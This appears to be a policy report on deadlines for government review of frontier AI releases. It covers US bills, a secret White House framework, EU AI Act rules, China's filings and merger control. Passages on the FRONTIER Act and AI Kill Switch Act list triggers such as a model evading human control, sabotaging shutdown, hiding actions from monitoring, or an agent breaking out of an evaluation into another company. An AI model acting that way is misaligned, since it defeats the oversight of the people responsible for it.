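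The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies while everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. This seems especially true of timing, because a company that knows how long a review usually takes can submit its model early enough to keep its launch date, while a competitor that doesn't has to guess.

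The framework's text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. No public copy appears to have emerged by early December. There also seem to be no published review times for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched or announced after the framework was complete. People outside the companies and the government therefore cannot tell whether a review under the framework takes three days or sixty, or whether officials have asked for further delays like the one that held up GPT-5.6.

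De Mooy accepts that some testing methods should remain classified, but she sees no security reason to hide the existence, duration or outcome of a review. She proposes annual unclassified statistics on all three. These would cost little to produce and would cover the most basic facts about the program. Export controls are a precedent for her approach, since the government has long published the technical thresholds for controlled hardware and encryption while keeping its assessment methods secret.

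The administration has since focused on companies' internal practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the government scrutiny planned in June with the September accord, which Trump characterized as "self-policing". To carry out the accord, the companies that signed it agreed at a December 3 meeting with officials to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That report gives no dates for the government's own reviews.

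### Voluntary review or licensing in fact

When the President signed the order, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued that its voluntary program was a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On June 26, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him correct. He was particularly troubled that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a license. He thought the administration itself did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

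Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, developed the argument after the White House declined to publish the framework. He acknowledges that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the President determine what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He objects to secret and unchecked control, but accepts that the government may need a power to restrict models and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. He wants Congress to create a temporary power, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Without such limits, he warns, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

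The administration says the program is voluntary, and the text of the order supports that claim. Kessler also defended the Anthropic letter as a response to a specific danger. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he told the House committee that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call."

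The Fable case is weaker evidence of licensing than Ball and Conner suggest. Anthropic launched the model without needing anyone's permission, and the government intervened three days later over a particular finding. This was closer to a product recall than to approval before sale. Anthropic objected that the finding did not justify "recalling a commercial model". The suspension also does not look like punishment for staying out of a voluntary program, since Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch. The agreement that ended the suspension looks more like licensing, because it gave the government a role in how Anthropic releases its next models.

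GPT-5.6 fits the description better. OpenAI held back a model that was ready for the public at the government's request and launched it once officials agreed. The company could legally have refused, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's models off the market in a single evening. Kessler later tied that action to the program. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. Companies that hear this from the head of the export control agency will not regard the program as entirely optional.

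So Ball and Conner are right about what happened to OpenAI in June and July, and the administration is right about what the order requires. It is much harder to judge whether a standing licensing system has existed since then. Both cases predate the framework, and the secrecy Conner criticizes leaves him with little evidence of how officials have treated later models. There has been no other public shutdown, but that may be because developers are waiting until officials are satisfied. Leicht thinks they will wait, and that no sane developer would now release a frontier model without doing so.

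The events of June were in some ways worse for a developer than formal licensing. Under a licensing law, a developer would normally know what to submit and what standard to meet, and would receive a decision it could show to customers. Anthropic took part in weeks of testing before launch and still lost both models on the fourth day of their release. It had no protection from the fact that the government had not objected during testing, because nothing in the order treats silence as clearance.

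Leicht also expects that officials will be able to control a model's release date without refusing the release. Once they have early access to the model, they can prolong the tests or return a call on Monday instead of Friday. Each delay may be too small to fight over, especially for a company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A fixed deadline for the review would make such delays easier to see.

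De Mooy would have the framework set a maximum period, after which release would be the default. Officials who wanted to continue a restriction would have to name their legal authority and give reasons. But developers already need no permission, so this default would add little unless it also kept the government from imposing export controls on day 31. The White House could promise in the framework not to do so, but it could also withdraw the promise, and a developer could not enforce it. Only Congress could make it binding. Under the American AI Security Act, for instance, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time, according to MeriTalk.

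## Bills under which a model may be released unless the government stops it

Several bills in Congress would let a developer release a frontier model without government clearance. An official who wants to stop the release would have to act first, and most of the deadlines apply to that official rather than the developer.

The *FRONTIER Act* is the most detailed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. Section 4(d) requires a developer to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the model's release. Nobody has to approve the report. Large developers must also keep a disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department, but it mostly identifies the company's owners and contacts.

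### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

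The Secretary must first issue a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must replace it with a final order, supported by a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

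| Step | Limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request for a hearing | 10 days from service of the provisional order | the Secretary may issue a final order without a hearing |
| Hearing and decision | 30 days from the request | none stated, but no final order can follow until the Secretary decides |
| Final order after a hearing | 7 days from the decision, and no later than day 45 | the provisional order lapses |
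| Renewal | 90 days from the final order | the final order lapses |
| Decision on a request to lift an order | 14 days from the request | none stated |

Under these rules the Secretary's silence mostly helps the developer. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the decision is due on day 40, and the Secretary then has until day 45 to issue a final order. If there is no decision on day 45, the provisional order lapses and the developer may release the model. The Secretary can no longer issue a final order, because a final order can only replace a provisional order still in force, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. The government could hardly rely on *Brock v. Pierce County* to act late, since the bill states what happens when the time runs out.

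The developer's position in court is weaker. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing, at which the government must disclose the information it relied on and show adequate evidence for the order. But no court may review a provisional order until a final one has replaced it, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A provisional order that lapses may therefore never come before a judge, so the Secretary could hold back a model for six weeks on thin evidence. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison.

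Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the export controls of June 2026, because the Commerce Department could argue that keeping models from foreign military intelligence is a different reason for restricting them.

The bill relies mainly on independent verification organizations to warn the Secretary in time to use the emergency power. These are private evaluators that the Commerce Department would license. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an evaluator. The bill does not require the Secretary to respond to a referral and sets no deadline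 for a response.

It is also unclear how officials would recognize an imminent catastrophe. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, makes this objection to the emergency powers that lawmakers and California officials proposed in November. The FRONTIER Act addresses it only in part. A final order needs a technical assessment if the Secretary has published assessment methods, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to.

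Trahan is now revising the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July text blocks all new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19 but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders.

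### The AI Kill Switch Act and two unfinished drafts

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down a system only after a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, escaping its developer's control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that nobody intended.

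The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as refused and the order stands. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order. A shutdown could therefore last indefinitely unless the department or the court lifts it. Defying the order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

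These rules make sense for an emergency already under way, but the bill is badly suited to stopping a release. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The department might argue that the exclusion does not apply once an agent breaks into another company, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill also covers only companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year, so a new company's first model would not be covered unless the department changed the definition.

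Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in January. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, sees signs that kill switches could win supermajorities in Congress. The bill might need that much support to override a veto by Trump, who opposes binding regulation.

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz are working on a revived AI safety bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As of September, they had announced the bill but not introduced it. No text seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the bill would let anyone stop a release, or for how long.

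On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system is widely used, which could mean anything from a published safety plan to an outside examination with a deadline. The announcement names no official who would use the emergency power and gives no time limits. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

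### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies, and after the June suspension it has an obvious interest in limiting what officials can do without a court.

The draft would let a federal judge in Washington decide whether to suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators who find an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department could then ask the judge to halt the model's release or use, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's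 control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the evaluator determines that the risk exists. If the draft really counts them from the end of the assessment, an evaluator who discovers the danger on the third day of a two-week assessment could wait until day 17 to report it. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, but the press has reported no deadline for the department to go to court or for the judge to rule.

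People who favor stronger regulation criticized the draft. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the company feared government action against itself more than it valued the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the department would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to it. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin concluded that a suspension might be harder to obtain than under existing law.

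Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also found the shutdown power weaker than in the FRONTIER Act. But he thought someone who takes safety seriously might accept that out of distrust of the executive branch. A President who disliked an AI company could easily abuse a power to shut down its models. The June suspension makes this concern more than theoretical, whether or not the evidence for the suspension was sound. Requiring a judge's consent is a reasonable safeguard. Calvin mostly objects to what the department would have to prove, and Congress could lower that standard while still requiring a judge's consent.

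Anthropic's position may have changed since then. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's November 30 outline includes independent safety testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

### The First Amendment argument for short clocks

If releasing a model counts as speech, the Constitution may require a short deadline for review and quick access to a judge. The argument starts with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors, who said they would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because Maryland's procedure could suppress a lawful film for too long. The censors had no deadline, and an exhibitor whose film they rejected had to bring the court case himself. In the one earlier appeal that the Court knew of, the exhibitor had waited four months for a first ruling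 and six to win on appeal.

The Court held that a censor must, within a brief and fixed period, either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor must also prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a later case about obscene photographs that customs officers had seized, the Court read the statute as giving the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. It excused delays that the owner of the photographs had caused.

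*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned a city ordinance on sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to decide on a license, but could not issue one until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises. The inspectors had no deadline, so an applicant could wait indefinitely. Six justices found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of them, required a decision within a reasonable fixed time and prompt court review. She did not require the city to bring the case itself, since its officials were not judging the content of particular works. The 2024 Senate bill had a similar gap, because its 90-day period began only on acceptance, which the office could delay.

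Anthropic's draft holds up best under these cases because the government has to go to a judge before it can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable because, for 45 days, a developer ordinarily cannot get a court to review a provisional order. The Act's exception for constitutional claims clearly covers a challenge to section 8 itself, but it may not cover a claim that a particular order violates the developer's right to free speech.

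It is disputed whether the constitutional limits on prior restraint apply to model weights. The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that export rules on encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials 90 days to decide on a license but set no limit for applications referred to the President. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. The panel also stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of numerical weights that way, so weights are more like the machine-readable code on which the panel expressed no view.

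Developers can reply that people communicate through a model's answers, even if they cannot read its weights. A federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, but she ruled early in the case.

Even if weights are speech, a court might not apply *Freedman*. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that *Freedman*'s procedural safeguards do not extend to content-neutral permit rules. The government would argue that it is regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer. That argument is persuasive for autonomous cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons, where the danger often lies in the information the model gives its user. Congress can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing a short deadline and prompt court review into the law.

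### A danger found a week before release

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model on October 8. On October 1, its outside evaluator determines that the model could give a small group substantial help in building a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary by October 4, which leaves the Secretary four days to act before the release. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment and, if the danger is urgent enough, without advance notice. An order served on October 5 would last until November 19 at the latest, and a final order issued on November 19 would run until February 17. A release three days away probably makes the risk impending, though the developer might argue that an unreleased model poses no imminent risk.

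If the Secretary is still undecided on October 8, the developer may release the model. The developer could also bring the release forward to October 2, before the referral is due. A pre-deployment review with a ban on early release would prevent both. But if the evaluator's alarm turns out to be false, the developer may lose up to 45 days, longer than the whole access period in the June executive order.

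A smaller developer has no licensed evaluator, so nobody may have a duty to warn the Secretary in time. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a dangerous capability found in testing may not count as an incident. The Secretary might first learn of it from the report the developer publishes on release day.

The other two bills would help less. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge before October 8. The AI Kill Switch Act would not yet let Homeland Security act, because nothing has happened outside the test.

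### Weights that nobody can recall

A FRONTIER Act order that arrives after the developer has published the model's weights binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It might reach a website that keeps hosting the files after receiving notice, but probably not a stranger who runs a copy on his own computers. The bill extends orders to modified versions of a model, but this does not change whom an order binds.

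The AI Kill Switch Act would work no better, since a developer cannot shut down a model on other people's machines. Going to a judge first would not help either once the files are public. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, had printed similar information.

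An order to stop the release of open weights is useful only if it arrives before the upload. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a deployed model's weights as a substantial modification that requires a new public report, but the developer can publish the report and the weights together. For weight releases only, Congress could require the report earlier, say 30 days before the release. The developer would have to wait but would still not need approval.

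## Deadlines and silence in European and Chinese AI rules

Deemed approval already exists in AI law, though not for the release of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act uses it for field tests of high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or built into regulated products such as medical devices. A frontier developer needs no EU clearance before a release. In China, a company usually cannot open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted its filing, and the officials have no firm deadline.

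The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It kept both of the Act's rules on silence and extended one to more systems.

### Thirty days to answer a test plan

Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a company test a high-risk system in real conditions before putting it on the market. According to the law firm Mishcon's *Article 60*, the company must first submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place, and the authority must approve both the test and the plan. If the authority "has not provided an answer within 30 days", both count as approved.

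This rule has a broad exception. In the copy of the Act published by activemind.legal, a German law firm, the test still needs an authorization "where national law does not provide for a tacit approval". A country whose law never introduced tacit approval therefore does not have to exclude it. Spanish and French law generally treat an agency's silence as consent, with many exceptions, whereas German administrative law does so only where a specific provision requires it. A company that submits the same plan in Madrid and Berlin could have permission in Madrid on day 31 but not in Berlin.

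Article 60 does not specify when the 30 days begin, though presumably they run from submission. It also does not provide for a pause or a restart. A more serious gap is that it requires an "answer" and not a decision. An authority that writes on day 29 to request more data has arguably answered, and no second deadline then applies. The company could reply that only a yes or a no counts, since otherwise the authority could avoid the deadline by sending any letter. That reading fits the purpose of the deadline better, but the wording allows both.

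A mistaken approval is unlikely to do lasting damage. The Act limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by another six, and generally requires the participants' informed consent. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authority can suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions, even if it never read the plan.

Until July, Article 60 covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Omnibus added AI in products such as medical devices and toys, so more kinds of test can now go ahead if the authority does not respond. AI in cars, aircraft and machinery comes under a new Article 60a, which lets each country choose whether to permit such tests. Article 60a applies most of Article 60's conditions but omits the paragraph with the 30-day rule. It also requires the company and the authority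 to agree on a plan, so a test cannot go ahead if the authority does not respond. The Omnibus does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that a car or a crane can injure bystanders who never consented to take part.

### Fifteen days to object to an emergency authorization

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must normally pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national authority authorize a system before that assessment is finished, for a limited time and for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. According to Mishcon's *Article 46*, the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, then inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days of being informed, the authorization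 "shall be deemed justified".

The 15-day rule does less for a company than the 30-day rule, because it applies only after a national authority has authorized the system. Nothing in Article 46 makes the company wait for the 15 days to pass, so the end of the period only removes the risk of an objection from elsewhere in the EU. If another country objects, the Commission must consult those involved and decide whether the authorization was justified, but has no deadline for the decision. An objection on day 14 could therefore leave the company selling a system for months without knowing whether it will have to withdraw it. If the national authority never answers the original request, the company has no authorization.

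The Omnibus did not amend Article 46. The article will have little practical use before December 2027, because the requirements it offers temporary relief from do not apply until then.

### No clearance for general-purpose models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition for being classified as a systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the notification may be due months before release.

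This deadline binds the developer, not the reviewer, and the notification only concerns how the Act classifies the model. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission has no deadline to respond. A developer that hears nothing should assume that the stricter duties apply, because the Act treats an exemption as exceptional. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

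The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but it can release the model without waiting for the Commission to check this work. In this respect the AI Act resembles the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can intervene later, and Article 93 allows it to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under EU merger control, by contrast, companies must wait for the Commission, but the deal is cleared if the Commission doesn't decide by its deadline.

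The European rules set no review deadline that an information request could pause or restart. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose and set a period for the reply. Before sending a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, for which the article sets no time limit. A developer can lawfully release its model while a request is pending, even if the reply is overdue.

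A late answer can still lead to a large fine. The Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, according to activemind.legal's *Article 101*. The maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The fine for a reply that arrives a week late would probably be far below the maximum, since the Commission must take the gravity and duration of a violation into account.

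The Omnibus added a daily penalty for products built on these models. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. If the AI Office issues a formal decision ordering such a company to provide information, it can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. The penalty gives the company a strong reason to answer quickly but does not suspend sales.

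A developer might still voluntarily delay a release while a request is open, much as OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at Washington's request. The Commission's power to order a recall gives the developer a reason to wait. Unlike under a review clock, the developer can weigh the drawbacks of waiting against the risk of a recall and choose its own release date.

A frontier developer may need advance clearance for one kind of product, a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces at a distance. Some high-risk systems require a conformity assessment by an outside body, and among the sensitive uses in Annex III this currently applies only to biometric systems. If a developer builds such a system on its own model, the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment and requires the Commission to entrust the work to approved assessors. The new provision sets no deadline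 for the assessors and does not specify what happens if they are slow, so a developer cannot treat silence as permission.

### China's two filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two overlapping procedures. The older one comes from its 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. Article 24 requires companies whose online services can influence public opinion or mobilize people to file information about their algorithms within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing normally comes after the launch.

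Article 25 gives the regulator 30 working days, about six weeks, to act on the filing. Within that time, it must record the filing and issue a number if the materials are complete, or refuse the filing and explain why if they are not. The period appears to run from receipt in both cases, so a company does not have to wait for acceptance before it starts. But a refusal has much the same effect as restarting the period. If the regulator refuses on the last day and the company takes ten working days to correct its materials, the second deadline falls 70 working days after the first filing.

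The provisions do not specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. This matters little for an ordinary recommendation algorithm, because the service is already running and the company lacks only the filing number it is supposed to display.

The written rules for generative AI look similar. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required both steps before a company offered its service to the public. The final text dropped the word "before", so, read literally, it would let a company launch a chatbot first and file within ten working days.

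In practice the CAC has kept the draft's order. It set up a separate filing for generative AI services, often called the large-model filing, which companies generally complete before opening a service to the public. A provincial office reviews the application first, then the national office. The review is more demanding than the word "filing" suggests. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers had to be acceptable. An app that only calls a model already filed can use a simpler registration with the provincial office.

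The Interim Measures set no deadline for deciding on a large-model filing. The limit of 30 working days applies to the algorithm filing, and the CAC does not appear to apply it to this longer review. China's general law on administrative licenses sets a stricter limit of 20 working days from acceptance, excluding time for tests and expert review, but it may not apply because the CAC calls its procedure a filing, not a license. Even if the law did apply, silence would count as consent only when an agency failed to decide on a renewal in time, so a company's first chatbot would not qualify for deemed approval.

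There is little evidence of how long the review takes. The CAC announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. The public list gives the date each filing was completed but not the date of application, so it doesn't show how long each service waited. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on March 16, 2023, and to the public on August 31. The rules were not yet in force for most of those five and a half months, which explains part of the gap.

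In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company that had failed on its first application for reasons that were never made clear. The company asked its peers what had worked for them and passed on its second attempt. The whole process took months. In June 2025 the same newspaper reported that applications from Apple and Alibaba for AI features on Chinese iPhones had stalled at the CAC, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. A few press reports cannot establish a typical waiting time, but the iPhone case suggests that the CAC can hold an application for reasons unrelated to the model, and the applicant has no deadline to invoke.

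### The same launch in Europe and China

Suppose a developer wants to launch the same new chatbot in Europe and China on September 1. In May it notified the Commission of the underlying model and applied to the Shanghai office of the CAC. By September 1 it has heard from neither. It may launch in Europe that day if it has fulfilled its own duties under the Act. The Commission's silence does not count as approval, because the developer never asked for any. In China it must keep waiting, and no rule limits how long. Chinese law allows suits against agencies that fail to act, but bringing one would risk the CAC's goodwill.

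The Chinese procedure might not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public there. A developer could therefore argue that it may upload the weights while its own chatbot is still waiting for the CAC.

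## Merger control, where information requests move the deadline

Companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. In the United States and the European Union, they may go ahead if the authority lets its deadline pass. However, a request for information can move the deadline by weeks or months, so the authority seldom has to choose between rushing a decision and missing the deadline.

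### The American second request

The American rules date from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (15 U.S.C. § 18a). In most large deals, both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and one of the two agencies reviews the deal. The companies must then wait 30 days, or 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash directly for their shares. The period starts when the agencies receive the filings. Even an incomplete filing can start it if the company explains why it is incomplete, so the agencies have less control over the start than a reviewer whose period begins only after it accepts a filing. The agencies can end the wait early.

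An agency that wants more information must ask for it before the first period ends, in what lawyers call a second request. The request usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply everything the agency asked for, or supply what they can and explain why the rest is missing. The agency cannot extend this second period itself, but it can ask a federal district court to, and the court must do so if a company has not substantially complied.

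A second request therefore restarts the clock, but only once. If the agency asks on day *r* and the companies take *a* days to answer, the wait ends on day *r* + *a* + 30. If the agency asks on day 30 and the companies take 120 days to answer, the wait ends on day 180. If they answer in 60 days, they can complete the deal on about day 120. The agency can lengthen the wait by at most a month by asking on the last day rather than the first, so the length of the wait usually depends more on how quickly the companies answer.

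In an ordinary merger, both companies have to answer their second requests, and the deadline depends on when the slower one does. In a tender offer, it depends only on when the buyer answers. Otherwise, a company that opposed a takeover could delay it by not answering its own request.

### Timing agreements

A second request can produce millions of documents. Once the companies deliver them and certify that they have substantially complied, the agency has 30 days to read them, decide whether the deal is unlawful and go to court to stop it. To get more time, the agencies ask for a timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to complete the deal for a set time even if the legal period has ended. Under the FTC's 2018 model agreement, the companies wait 60 to 90 days after substantial compliance. In the example above, a 90-day promise would move the earliest completion date from day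 180 to day 240.

The companies do not have to sign an agreement to wait longer than the statute requires. *After Responding to the Second Request*, a text for antitrust lawyers, lists this decision among the choices they face, along with when to certify compliance. They often have good reason to agree, because an agency that has run out of time may sue to protect its position, and a lawsuit takes much longer than another two months of review. Agency staff may also accept a search of fewer employees' files in return for more time. A buyer can also give the agency extra days by withdrawing its notice and refiling it.

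The companies and the agency therefore often negotiate the completion date, but the statute also lets the companies comply with the information request, wait 30 days and complete the merger unless the agency persuades a judge to block it. OpenAI had no comparable deadline to bargain with when it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Justice Department recently began offering companies "Expedited Consideration", according to the law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). Companies that choose it first hand over material on the questions most likely to decide the case. In return, the department decides about five weeks later whether to end the investigation, narrow it or continue with a full review.

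### What American silence leaves open

If the second period ends without a lawsuit or a timing agreement, the companies may complete the deal, but they have not received an approval. Under Section 18a, an agency that did not act can still bring a case against the same deal later. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 and let it go ahead, then sued in December 2020 to undo it. A federal judge ruled for the company, by then called Meta, in November 2025.

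In August 2021 the FTC began sending warning letters to companies whose deals it had not finished investigating. *Merger Review Materials*, a collection of antitrust documents, includes a sample. In the letters, the FTC warned that its investigation was still open and that the companies would complete the deal at their own risk. The letters did not change anyone's legal position, since the FTC could have sued later anyway, but they made the FTC's silence less reassuring to companies.

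Many investigations end without any announcement. The law firm Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2025) reports that no agency action was the most common outcome of second-request investigations that ended in the third quarter of 2025. At least four ended without any public statement. Agencies rarely explain publicly why they let a deal through. Dechert counts nine such statements in Trump's two terms and none under Biden.

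A favorable federal decision also does not bind the states. The Justice Department investigated Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery for eight months and published a fairly long explanation of why it would not object. A coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block the deal.

The power to sue later would be a weaker safeguard for AI models than it is for mergers, because a court can order a merged company to sell a business but cannot recall weights that the public has downloaded.

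### Sixty days and ten months

Significant American merger investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted an average of 9.9 months from the announcement of the deal, according to Dechert. The two statutory waiting periods account for only 60 of those roughly 300 days. The remaining time covers preparing the filing, answering the second request, negotiating settlements and extra time under timing agreements. The average was more than two months shorter than in 2025. Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* puts the median for 2025 at 11.6 months, up from 9.1 in 2017.

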